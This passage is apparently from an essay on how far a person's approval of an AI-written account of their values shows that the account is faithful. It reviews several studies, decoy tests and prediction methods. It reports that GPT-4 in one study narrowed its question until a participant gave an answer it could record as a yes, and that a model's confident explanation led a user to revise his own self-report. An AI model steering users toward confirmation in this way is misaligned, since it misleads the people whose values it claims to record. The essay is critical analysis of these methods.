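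GPT-4 titled her card "Religious Adherence" and wrote that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card's list included "feelings of loyalty and blessing", neither of which she had mentioned. It left out her fear and her concern for how others would feel, which was the closest she came to naming something she attends to when choosing. Shortly before writing the card, GPT-4 had asked her whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values. She agreed to both in nearly the same words, so part of what she contributed came from GPT-4's question.

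When GPT-4 asked whether the card was accurate, she replied "Yes exactly", then added that it was accurate only if the user was a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 explained that the card was about her personally and asked again, and this time she said no. It then narrowed the question to her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends without a revised card.

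She had noticed a serious error and objected to it three times, so the third and fourth premises of the argument for confirmation held. The procedure still failed because GPT-4 kept narrowing the question until she gave an answer it could treat as a yes. It also reassured her that the card would guide only its interactions with her, but the project was collecting cards for a model everybody would use. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but a count of approvals would probably have included hers.

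### Cards that suit more than one person

Many participants apparently approved cards that GPT-4 had first written for somebody else. The system compared each new card with those already collected. If another prompt classified an existing card as expressing the same value, the person saw the existing card and said how well it represented them. The 500 interviews produced only 85 distinct cards, so most people must have been matched this way. When Klingefjord and colleagues later asked people about the merged cards, 95% felt well represented by theirs.

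The matches may well have been good, since the system chose them for similarity. But a card written from a stranger's interview can't include much that is specific to the person reading it. Maria could be matched with a card from someone else who didn't want to put a parent in a home, and it wouldn't mention that she can't give up her job. That omission matters if a chatbot is using the card to advise Maria, but not if a developer only wants to know which values are common.

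No participant saw a decoy, meaning a card known to be wrong. In the closest step, participants saw six cards, some from the question they had picked and some from the other two, and selected the ones they thought wise to apply to their own question. They selected cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3%.

Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise, so that a value someone expressed about parenting can also guide an answer about abortion. But the same figures would appear if the cards were so broad that they appealed to nearly everyone on any subject, as Barnum statements do. Neither reading is secure, because the system chose the six cards by taking the most popular and newest ones and keeping those most similar to the person's own. That selection would make the two percentages similar even if a random card from another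 question would have seemed out of place.

People passed over more than 60% of the cards they saw, which counts against the simplest version of the Barnum explanation. They were less selective in the rest of the study. When asked to approve their own card, the merged card or its place in the final ranking, about nine in ten said yes each time. The rates aren't directly comparable because choosing from six cards is a different task from judging one, but choosing at least made people leave some cards out.

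*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions of values that AI systems and institutions could share, and presents Moral Graph Elicitation as an early example. It describes the method as filtering out slogans to reveal the criteria that guide people's decisions. The run with 500 Americans shows that people like the results, but it didn't collect the evidence about their decisions needed to show that the method reveals the criteria they actually use.

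### Schwartz's values and the questionnaire

The two later studies could compare the model with something besides approval, because both used Schwartz's list of values, which has ten in its shorter version. Maria never explained why she won't put her father in a home or why she can't give up her job, and her reasons could have involved any of those ten values.

| Value | What it covers | A reason Maria might give |
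|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | "I want to run my own life." |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | "I'd go mad at home all day." |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment | "I like my evenings out with people from work." |
| Achievement | Success through showing competence | "I've only just been promoted." |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | "Forty people report to me." |
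| Security | Safety and stability | "We'd lose the flat without my salary." |
| Conformity | Not upsetting people or breaking norms | "My brothers would never forgive me for a home." |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | "My parents nursed theirs, and so will I." |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to you | "He'd be lonely in there." |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | "Nobody should have to end up in one of those places." |

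Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as tradition and conformity tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The longer version has 19 values. It splits some of the ten, so that security becomes personal and societal security, and adds others such as humility and "face" (protecting one's public image).

People usually take the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure these values. The 19-value version consists of 57 short statements about an imaginary person, three for each value, such as "It is important to them to be wealthy". Respondents say how much this person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The researcher averages the three answers for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all 57:

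score for a value = average of its three answers − average of all 57 answers

The subtraction corrects for people who rate everything highly. Someone who averages 5 on tradition and 5 overall scores zero for tradition, meaning it matters to them about as much as their other values.

The questionnaire is a useful standard for comparison because people complete it without seeing a model's account of their values. But they are still describing themselves, and they may misread questions or answer in ways that make them look good.

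### A month of chatting

In the study by Yun and colleagues, the 20 participants chatted with "Day", a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to behave like a curious friend. Its prompt didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about work, friends, games and dinner, over periods ranging from one week to more than seven. They also filled in the 57-item questionnaire. In a two-hour interview, they then judged AI's interpretations of their chats, using a set of tests called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

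The most useful of these tests included deliberately wrong answers. Four AI personas answered five questions as the participant. Two questions were the same for everyone, one about wealth and one about community and individual freedom. The other three were questions the participant would ask a possible friend, such as what love means to them. One persona worked from the participant's chats and another from their questionnaire scores. The other two were decoys, one with random values and one designed as the participant's opposite. Participants rated each answer from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing which persona had written it.

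Yun and colleagues converted the average ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 6 as 100%. These percentages aren't shares of people or of correct answers.

| Persona | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Based on questionnaire | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
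| Opposite of the person | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

People could clearly tell the informed personas from the decoys, which the values interview can't show. The random persona, which was based on no information about the person, still scored halfway up the scale, partly because, as some participants noticed, its answers were pleasant and general enough to suit any value. So the chat persona's 77% is better read as 26 points above an uninformed answer than as 77% accuracy.

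Even the 26 points may not all be due to values. The chat persona also used facts about people and copied their writing style. One woman said its answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights. The ratings covered both an answer's content and its wording, and participants sometimes said they agreed with a statement but would never have put it that way. The questionnaire persona used only 19 numbers and had neither advantage, but it scored within four points of the chat persona. With 20 people, that gap is too small to show which source is better.

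The opposite persona was also easy to spot as a decoy. Several people recognised it at once, and its errors were much larger than the change from "never" to "You'd prefer not to" in a restatement of Maria's words. Still, some people accepted both personas. One man gave the top rating to the chat persona and to its opposite because, he said, they were "not contradictory". He may have held both views, as people often do about freedom and community, but in that case his high rating for the chat persona is weak evidence of which he puts first.

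### Choosing between two profiles

Yun and colleagues also had a model answer the 57 questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats. Participants saw two unlabelled charts, one of the model's answers and one of their own, and chose the one that better represented their values. Fifteen of the 20 chose the chart of their own answers. If they had been guessing, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 4% of the time.

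These people did better than Sundberg's students did with their personality descriptions, but their task was easier because they were recognising a self-portrait rather than a psychologist's account of them. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that the model was wrong wherever the charts differed. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one thought she had misread some of the questions, and another said she had kept to the middle of the scale, as she thought Koreans tend to.

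The researchers also compared the two sets of answers directly. The correlation was about 0.58 at the level of whole values. The model gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. For comparison, two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be within one point 44% of the time. A model could beat that rate by giving everybody the same sensible profile, since most people rate kindness to their friends above power over others.

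Weighted kappa corrects for this kind of luck, so a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41) and averaged about 0.25 across all 19 values. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model was within one point on 75% of answers, yet kappa was 0.01. This is most likely because nearly everyone rates this value highly and the model did too, so its ratings barely distinguished one person from another. A restatement such as "You value thinking for yourself" would have the same weakness, because it would fit almost anyone.

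The model also tended to overstate values to do with autonomy and understate tradition and power. In a completely different task, Russo and colleagues found that models bring up autonomy far more often than people do, so this tendency probably comes from the models and not from the sample of 20 people in their twenties. Restatement C ("You care about your father, but your independence comes first") is therefore the kind of mistake to expect.

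Other mistakes came from reading too much into a remark. The model rated wealth as unimportant to one man partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. It gave a woman 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, because she had written, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist." She had given herself a 3 and explained that she didn't much care what others thought of her. The model had confused private embarrassment with concern for public image. Both people objected, so at least some of these errors are easy for the person to catch once they see the evidence.

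### The man who changed his answer

The evidence can also support the opposite conclusion, as it does with P6, a PhD student. The model scored his concern for his country's security at 2, while he scored it at 5. Writing in the first person as P6, the model explained that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats. When P6 read this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

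Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. The model had no evidence about how much P6 valued national security. It gave him a low score because he hadn't mentioned the subject, and it supplied a fluent explanation. People can care a good deal about living in a stable country without ever mentioning it to a chatbot, especially if their country is already stable. But after seeing the score and explanation, P6 began to doubt the answer he had given earlier.

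He may also have been right to change his mind. It is easy to give a 5 to a statement that sounds responsible, and P6 himself said that people use surveys to make themselves feel better. He thought the model had elsewhere detected a wish to be rich that his own answers had hidden, but that "leaks through" when he talked about his PhD. There is no way to tell from the study which of his two answers about security was more accurate.

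The order of events suggests that the model's explanation persuaded P6. When he compared the two unlabelled charts earlier in the interview, he preferred his own. He yielded to the model on this question only after reading its reasoning. If the researchers had recorded only his final reaction, it would have looked like confirmation of a correct inference.

A historian in the same study handled a similar disagreement differently. She had rated herself 5 for caring about nature, and the model rated her 2. She thought the lower score was fair in one respect, because she wasn't doing much for the cause, but she still said she cared about nature a lot. She distinguished what she did, which was close to what the model had measured, from what mattered to her. P6 had no such distinction to use in response to the model's claim that he didn't think about security.

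By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues note that they studied perceived rather than actual alignment, and that showing people explanations may have increased acceptance. Participants also saw everything in the same order. Most came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and their average age was 23. Older people with more traditional values might have found the model's account of their values less convincing, given the values it tended to understate.

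### Answers given before the model's account

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tests a system that describes how someone's values show in different relationships. The test relies on the fact that people can't defer to an account they haven't read. Eighteen people provided 79 message histories with friends, family, colleagues and groups. The system split each history into conversations wherever there was a gap of more than two hours, and an open model, Gemma 3 27B, rated the person on Schwartz's ten values in each conversation. The system then averaged the ratings into a profile for each relationship.

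The model rated each value from 1, for acting against it, to 5, for showing it strongly. It could also answer "no data" if the conversation had no evidence either way, as with national security in P6's chats. Offering this option didn't ensure that a model used it when evidence was missing. When the researchers tried the system on their own messages, 38% of Gemma's numerical ratings were 1s, compared with 3.4% for the stronger GPT-5.2. In about 70% of the cases where Gemma gave a 1, GPT-5.2 answered "no data".

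The researchers then told the model that absence of evidence is not evidence that someone lacks a value. The number of 1s fell by 53%, though 1s still made up 20% of Gemma's ratings. Some were defensible, such as reading procrastination as weak evidence against conformity, so the model also scored the strength of its evidence, and the system gave weakly supported ratings less influence. This makes one unmentioned value less likely to determine a whole profile, though it doesn't remove the error.

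People's messages also reveal more about some values than others. Gemma found evidence about self-direction, stimulation or conformity in more than 94% of conversations, but about tradition in only 18%. This may help explain why Yun and colleagues' model understated tradition, since people who value it may rarely have reason to mention it. An account of Maria based on her ordinary messages could describe her independence in detail but include almost nothing about what she thinks children owe their parents.

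### What the two odds ratios mean

Koo and colleagues first tested whether the profiles differed between relationships. They built each profile from 70% of the conversations, then had a classifier use only the value ratings to guess which relationship each remaining conversation came from. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for random guessing. The odds of a correct guess (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were twice what they would be by chance (odds ratio 2.00).

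The profiles therefore contain some information about relationships, but that information may not be about values. One man scored high on achievement in a group devoted to speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible), and he attributed the score to what the group talked about. Even if he cared no more about achievement there than anywhere else, a classifier could recognise the group by his high score.

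The other test compared the profiles with what people believed about themselves. Before seeing any results, participants rated their agreement with up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward my boss than toward my sister" on a five-point scale. The system chose the comparisons with the largest differences it had found, but put the two relationships in random order. Each statement was therefore about as likely to contradict the system's finding as to match it, and someone who agreed with every statement would, on average, have given the system no support.

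People's answers tended to match what the system had found. For each standard deviation increase in the difference it found, the odds of an answer closer to agreement rose by a factor of 1.78. That would raise an even chance of agreeing with a statement to 64%. Excluding neutral answers, people's answers went in the same direction as the system's finding 71.2% of the time.

This is the best evidence in the three studies that a model's account can match something people already believed. Its main weakness is that the questions covered only differences the system had found, so the test couldn't detect a difference that mattered to the person but never appeared in their messages. Even on the system's strongest findings, nearly three in ten of people's non-neutral answers contradicted the system.

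The test also can't detect a bias that affects every relationship equally. If Gemma overstated everyone's self-direction by a full point with friends, parents and colleagues, the comparisons between those relationships would stay the same. A system could therefore do well on this test and still write restatement C about most of its users.

### Why people revised their answers

After answering, participants explored their profiles and could open the conversations behind them. Some then changed their minds. One man found results "Completely opposite" to his answers. After reading the conversations and the model's reasons, he said he couldn't dispute the ratings and hadn't been thinking of all his conversations with those people. A woman was surprised that she showed so much self-direction with her boss, until her messages reminded her how much freedom her boss gave her.

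This looks like what happened to P6, but these two people could read their old messages, written before the system existed, and decide whether the model had understood them. P6 had only an explanation of why there was no evidence. A revision prompted by forgotten evidence is more likely to be a discovery than one prompted by a confident explanation of missing evidence, though a persuasive explanation could also have influenced how people reread their messages.

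People also found grounds in the messages to object. The model had read one man's effort on a project as concern for the group, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". Another man rejected a low rating for universalism because the exchange with his mother had been a joke. In a third case, the model had taken threatening religious language literally when it came from an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. Some people who found such errors still thought the overall differences between their relationships were plausible.

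Koo and colleagues base their account of these changes of mind on interviews and didn't repeat the questions afterwards, so it is unknown how many people revised their answers or how long the changes lasted. The answers people gave in advance are stronger evidence. If the researchers had asked only at the end, they would probably have found more agreement and been less able to explain it.

The system also reports only "demonstrated values", the ones a person expresses in a particular relationship, rather than what the person values overall. Some participants noticed the difference. One said he valued achievement "way more than I expressed in conversations". His profile could have been faithful to his words and still left out something important about him.

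### What the three designs can detect

| | Moral Graph Elicitation | VAPT | *Value Faces* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's source | An interview about a choice | Casual chats with a bot | Existing messages to other people |
| What people judged | Their own card | Unlabelled answers and charts | Statements about two relationships |
| Had they seen the model's conclusion? | Yes | Yes, but without a label | No |
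| Could they reject something wrong? | Only if their card happened to be wrong | Yes, a random and an opposite persona | Yes, statements in the wrong direction |
| What could slip through | Any error that people approve of | Small errors in a familiar voice | Omissions, and errors common to all relationships |

The ranking changes if the studies are judged by the quality of their source material. The values interview asked people directly about choices that mattered to them and pressed them for reasons, which is probably the best way to find out why Maria can't give up her job. The other two systems worked from what people happened to write. Klingefjord and colleagues may therefore have produced the most faithful accounts of the three, but their results provide the weakest evidence of faithfulness.

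The later designs use ratings on a fixed list, which are easy to compare with a questionnaire but can't express a conflict like Maria's or the reason behind it. Thousands of people could have the same high ratings for benevolence and security without ever having had to choose between a father and a job. None of the studies put decoys next to a written paragraph like the one a chatbot would show Maria.

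They also did little to check the accounts against what people had written or said. Koo and colleagues decided against using outside readers because that would have exposed private messages to strangers who lacked the context to interpret them. Yun and colleagues were studying people's perceptions and didn't set out to measure the model's accuracy. Klingefjord and colleagues reported no such check, although their interviews would have been the easiest to check against. For example, anyone reading the transcript of the woman who received the "Religious Adherence" card could see within a few minutes that nobody had mentioned loyalty or blessing.

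## How much a yes proves and how to make it prove more

If a developer keeps only the restatements that people confirm, some will still be unfaithful. The unfaithful share depends on the same three quantities as the approval rate: the share of drafts that are faithful (p), the share of faithful drafts that people confirm (a), and the false acceptance rate (b).

The confirmed drafts consist of faithful ones (pa) and unfaithful ones ((1 − p)b), so:

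chance that a confirmed draft is faithful = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 drafts are faithful (p = 0.7). If people confirm 95% of the faithful drafts (a = 0.95) and 60% of the unfaithful ones (b = 0.6), they confirm 665 faithful drafts and 180 unfaithful ones. So 79% of the 845 confirmed drafts are faithful. In the table, only b changes.

| b | An error that people might confirm this often | Drafts approved | Confirmed drafts that are faithful |
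|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | "You're comfortable with putting your father in a home" | 72.5% | 92% |
| 0.6 | "Your independence comes first" | 84.5% | 79% |
| 0.9 | "You'd prefer not to put your father in a home" | 93.5% | 71% |

These numbers are illustrative, though they roughly follow the earlier guesses about first drafts and about which errors Maria would catch. A draft has a 70% chance of being faithful before anyone asks her about it. In the b = 0.9 row, which has the highest approval, her "yes" raises that chance by only one percentage point.

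A "yes" multiplies the odds that a draft is faithful by a/b. With a = 0.95, that is about 1.6 when b = 0.6 and 4.75 when b = 0.2. Raising a to 1 would hardly change these figures, so most of the useful changes to the procedure are ones that lower b.

The formula works for either kind of faithfulness, although p and b are much harder to measure for faithfulness to the person. If Maria would have confirmed the opposite ranking just as readily, b equals a for that ranking and her "yes" doesn't change the odds.

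### Why an approval rate settles little

Suppose people approve 89% of a product's restatements, which is about the share of participants who felt well represented after the values interview. Suppose also that they approve 95% of the faithful ones (a = 0.95). The product might then be faithful 90% of the time (p = 0.9), with people approving 35% of its unfaithful restatements (b = 0.35). In that case, 96% of the approved restatements are faithful. But the same approval rate fits a product that is faithful only half the time (p = 0.5), if people approve 83% of its unfaithful restatements (b = 0.83). Then only 53% of the approved restatements are faithful.

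A developer who knew b could work backwards:

p = (approval rate − b) ÷ (a − b)

Decoys are the direct way to estimate b. Showing people 100 of them gives an estimate within about 10 percentage points. If people accept 35 of the 100, p is probably between 0.88 and 0.91. If they accept 83, p could be anything from 0 to nearly 0.7, because b is now so close to a that a small error in b changes p a lot. Even so, that acceptance rate would show that a "yes" to this product means very little.

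### Decoys and close choices

A decoy has to be about as hard to spot as the model's real mistakes. Yun and colleagues' opposite persona is too easy to spot, so it would make b look much lower than it is. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a better method in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, a study in which people checked AI answers about conservation articles. They asked the model for plausible but wrong answers, and one of the researchers then edited these to match the correct answers in format and level of detail. A developer could do the same with a transcript, asking the model for a restatement that adds a ranking the person never gave or softens a "never".

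Decoys mainly measure b. They might also lower it if people know that some restatements contain deliberate errors, although people looking for errors will probably reject faithful ones more often too. The main objection to decoys is ethical, because a false account of someone's values could have a lasting influence on their attitudes, even if the developer says afterwards which one was false. In the tablet experiments, false answers still influenced people's attitudes a week later. It seems better to use decoys with a few hundred informed volunteers than with every user.

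People can choose between two restatements that differ in one important respect instead of judging a single one. *Science versus the stars* (2008), a study of 52 students, shows why this can help. When the students rated how accurate their descriptions were, the study found a Barnum effect for both personality profiles and horoscopes. But when they had to choose between a real description and a bogus one, they picked their real personality profile more often than chance and couldn't pick out their real horoscope. High ratings could easily have hidden this difference. Discover's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?* points out two limits of the test: people fell well short of perfect accuracy with only one fake to reject, and the real scores came from a questionnaire they had filled out weeks before.

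Someone may also choose a restatement because it sounds nicer. Carlson (1983) had a way to check for this in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, the preprint of the astrology study described earlier. Each subject had a partner with the same star sign who saw the same three descriptions, none of them written about the partner. If partners picked the subject's description as often as the subjects did, that description was just more appealing. A developer could similarly ask strangers which of Maria's two restatements describes them better.

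A yes-or-no question lets people reject a wrong restatement, but a choice between two makes them pick one even if both are wrong. Suppose the rival is always unfaithful, and people pick a faithful draft over it 80% of the time (a = 0.8) but pick at random when the draft is unfaithful too (b = 0.5). If 70% of drafts are faithful (p = 0.7), a chosen draft is faithful 79% of the time, the same as for the plain "yes" at b = 0.6. A "neither" button that lowered b to 0.3 without changing a would raise this to 86%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a choice without "neither" could add a lot of work and prove no more than a plain "yes".

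### Quotations beside each claim

A restatement could quote the person's own words next to each claim, so that the person doesn't have to rely on memory. Experiments on checking AI answers suggest that such quotes can help or hurt, depending on how the system picks them.

Irons and colleagues had people judge answers using either the full article, three passages from it found by a keyword search, or a model's justification of the answer. People with the passages were about as accurate as people with the full article, and faster. The justifications also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors. For complicated answers, the full article may still be better.

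*HoT* (2025) had 63 students judge whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. For some students, the model highlighted key facts in the answers. They took 47 seconds per question, compared with 62 for students without highlights, and accepted 84% of correct answers rather than 79%, but they caught only 55% of wrong answers rather than 72%. In the formula, highlighting raised a slightly and b from 0.28 to 0.45. With p = 0.7, the chance that an accepted answer is correct falls from 87% to 81%. Students varied a lot, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result shows how a feature can make people faster and more likely to approve while making their approval weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

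One likely explanation for the difference is that the highlights marked what the model had relied on, which made even a wrong answer look well supported. A keyword search, by contrast, returns the closest passage whether or not it supports the claim.

For restatement C ("You care about your father, but your independence comes first"), a search might put "I'd never put Dad in a home" beside the first half and "But I can't give up my job" beside the second. Maria would see that she had mentioned her job, not independence, and that nothing she said ranked either one above her father. She would also see "never" next to any sentence that softened it. If the model instead picked the quotation and added that her job "shows how much you value your independence", she might well believe it.

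People also have to read the quotations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which two passages of evidence were one click away. In that study, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. That is encouraging, but these people had agreed to check facts, while Maria wants advice about her father, so the quotations should probably be visible without a click.

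### Asking what is missing

Quotations can't reveal an omission, because there is no claim to put them beside. A developer could ask "What have I left out?", but Maria would have to answer while looking at a paragraph that seems complete. She would probably catch more omissions if she named the three things that matter most to her before seeing the draft, then looked for each one in it. Fox and colleagues found that model judges caught more omissions when they listed the facts first, although they still missed most of them.

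Nobody seems to have tested this on people reading about their own values. It takes a minute or two of effort just when they want to be finished, and some will leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

### Asking about a concrete case

A restatement of someone's values should imply what they would do in particular cases, and people can often judge a case more easily than a summary. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". That participant would presumably have confirmed a perfect restatement of the rule.

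To test restatement C, the chatbot could ask Maria to imagine that a place has come up in a good care home ten minutes away and that her father is willing to go. If C is right, she would accept it. If she says she would first ask her brothers to help pay for a carer, that counts against C, even if she confirmed it a minute earlier. If she says she would accept the place, C may be right that her independence comes first, or she may just want to do what her father wants.

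So the chatbot should ask again with one detail changed, so that her father is unwilling to go. If she would still take the place, that supports C. If she refuses, her father's wishes seem to matter more to her than C implies. If she says she doesn't know, restatement A is the best of the three because it leaves the conflict open.

Answering two questions like these takes longer than pressing a button, and people don't always do what they say they would do in imaginary cases. The questions can also be upsetting. Maria may not want to picture her father in a home just to check a chatbot's restatement of her values.

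### Waiting and leaving gaps

The end of a conversation with a chatbot may be a bad time to ask someone to confirm their values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people gave advice over several phases, one of them with the help of a language model. While they were using it, their value priorities shifted towards a more personal focus, but the shift had receded by the next task. All three systems tested had this effect. Someone asked to confirm "your independence comes first" right after talking to a chatbot may find the statement more convincing than they would later.

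Asking again a few days later would avoid this temporary effect. If the two answers were independent, with b = 0.6 each time, two confirmations would raise the chance that a draft is faithful from 79% to 85%. The answers won't be fully independent, because whatever made Maria overlook an error on Monday may well make her overlook it on Friday.

People also drop out when they have to wait. Carlson began with 256 subjects, but only 177 remained for the test in which they tried to pick out their own descriptions. Many lost interest, and some moved away during the eight to ten weeks it took to prepare the materials.

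A model can also say when it doesn't have enough evidence, as Koo and colleagues let theirs do with the "no data" option. This helps mostly by raising p, because the model leaves out claims it would otherwise have guessed. Telling Maria "You haven't said why you can't give up your job" also prompts her to give the reason herself instead of just agreeing with a guess. But a model that is too cautious will produce a short, dull restatement that is of little use to an adviser.

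### Predicting choices that the restatement was not built from

These changes still rely on Maria's opinion of a description of herself. The alternative is to test whether the restatement predicts choices that the model hasn't seen. Maria answers some new questions without seeing the restatement. Another model then reads only the restatement and predicts her answers. A vague restatement like B ("You value compassion and balance") would lead to poor predictions however much she liked it.

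Li and colleagues used this kind of test to compare ways of eliciting preferences. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, then predicted their judgements of new cases. It often predicted better from their answers than from a paragraph people had written about their own preferences, but for the moral question the advantage wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also found no sign that the questioning had changed people's later judgements.

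A written account can carry a lot of this information. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a model compressed examples of a person's ratings into a description of their values. The description kept over 70% of what was useful in the examples for predicting other ratings, and it predicted those ratings better than demographics did.

The predictor must see only the restatement, though. In *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) had GPT-4o write profiles of ten people who had played a game about digital privacy, then predict their answers to ten new scenarios. One profile calls a player "a liminal figure, situated between digital competence and moral vulnerability", which the player could hardly confirm or deny. But when making its predictions, the model could also use detailed records of the game,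 so correct predictions wouldn't show that the profile was any good.

A prediction score also means little without something to compare it with. People agree about many things, so a model can do fairly well by giving everybody the most common answer. People also don't always answer the same question the same way twice, which limits how well a model can do. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, had a model predict their answers to a long-running survey of attitudes and background, and asked them the same questions again two weeks later. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) ran a harder test in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. After an hour-long interview with a model, 46 people answered 25 questions, most of them dilemmas with three or four options and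 no correct answer.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted | Dilemma answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| No interview | 60.4% (demographics only) | 39.2% (nothing about the person) |
| Summary of the interview | 68.7% | 38.8% |
| Full interview | 69.4% | 40.0% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | Not measured |

In the survey, a summary did almost as well as the full transcript, closing 43% of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency, compared with 47% for the transcript. For the dilemmas, neither was any better than knowing nothing about the person.

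The interviews may not have covered what the dilemmas asked about. Park and colleagues report that their interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Su and colleagues had a second model search their transcripts without knowing how people had answered. In 782 combinations of person and dilemma, it found only nine explicit statements about the kind of situation in the dilemma. Where it found any relevant evidence, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time.

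This weakness extends beyond one small study, since Park and colleagues' interviews also didn't improve predictions of how people played economic games for real money. What people say about themselves seems to predict their other opinions much better than it predicts how they will settle a conflict.

Su and colleagues suggest asking about concrete trade-offs like the ones the model will have to predict, preferably ones the person has faced. They had already tried four fixed questions along these lines, including one about a forced compromise, and these didn't help. They also advise against letting an AI agent make value-laden choices for someone without checking with them. An agent with a confirmed restatement of Maria's values should still ask her before it accepts a place for her father.

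### How high a prediction score can go

People's own consistency is a useful benchmark for a model's accuracy, but a model can exceed it. If Maria gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

Consistency also varies with the question. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked 404 people which of two patients should get a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked people about such cases on ten occasions over two weeks and found that models trained on a person's answers from different days made different predictions.

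A prediction test also needs a score that penalises invented rankings. According to restatement A, Maria hasn't resolved the conflict, so a model reading it should give each outcome about a 50% chance. A model reading C might be 90% sure that the father moves out. If the real chance is 50%, both models will on average have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, so they would tie on the measure that Li and colleagues used. Squaring the errors separates them, with an average penalty of 0.25 for A and 0.41 for C.

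A developer should also compare the score with how well other people's restatements predict the same person's choices. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with value profiles, and sorts the other participants' profiles into five groups by how much they differ from the person's own. If a very different person's restatement predicts Maria's choices as well as hers does, hers contains little that is specific to her.

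### When choices betray values

People don't always act on their values, so a restatement can fail this test and still be true. Maria might want to keep her father at home but put him in a home because she is exhausted and her brothers won't help, and regret it for years. A restatement that predicted her choice would have described her circumstances rather than her values.

Judging an account by how well it predicts decisions can also favor one that contains no values. "You have a mortgage, two brothers who don't help, and a boss who won't let you work from home" might predict Maria's decision better than any list of values.

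Asking about hypothetical cases avoids some of this, because Maria can say what she thinks she should do without facing the consequences. But these answers are unstable too. Keswani and colleagues found that some people changed their answers as their way of deciding became simpler, while others seemed to change at random. They think AI should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but they admit that one can't tell which is which from choices alone.

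A reasonable compromise is to test the restatement only against choices the person still endorses after thinking them over. This still relies on self-report, since Maria has to say which choices she stands by, but she would be judging particular decisions rather than a flattering paragraph. If the restatement fails to predict even those choices, the developer should check whether the interview covered the subject before concluding that the restatement is at fault.

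### Other reasons to ask

Asking people to confirm a draft can be worthwhile even when a "yes" proves little. In the example with b = 0.6, people reject 155 of the 1,000 drafts, 120 of which are unfaithful. Asking removes 40% of the unfaithful drafts, and the developer loses 35 faithful ones, which the model can show again after another question or two. For plain errors, such as confusing Maria's father with her mother, b is probably close to zero, which means asking removes nearly all of them.

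Asking can also obtain consent, but a single confirm button can't record both whether the restatement is right and whether the person agrees to its use. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people rated what a model had inferred about them for accuracy, and separately for how useful, intrusive and comfortable it was. They also set access for personalisation, advertising, and AI tools that act for them. Maria might agree that she can't stand living with her father and still not want an agent to know it when it writes to her brothers.

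People should also have the right to correct an account of their values. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) studies systems that recommend films or hotels from a written profile of the user. The user can delete a dislike that the system inferred wrongly, or add an interest in horror films, without first establishing that the rest of the profile is accurate. Maria should be able to change the account of her values in the same way, even if the transcript suggests that she was right the first time.
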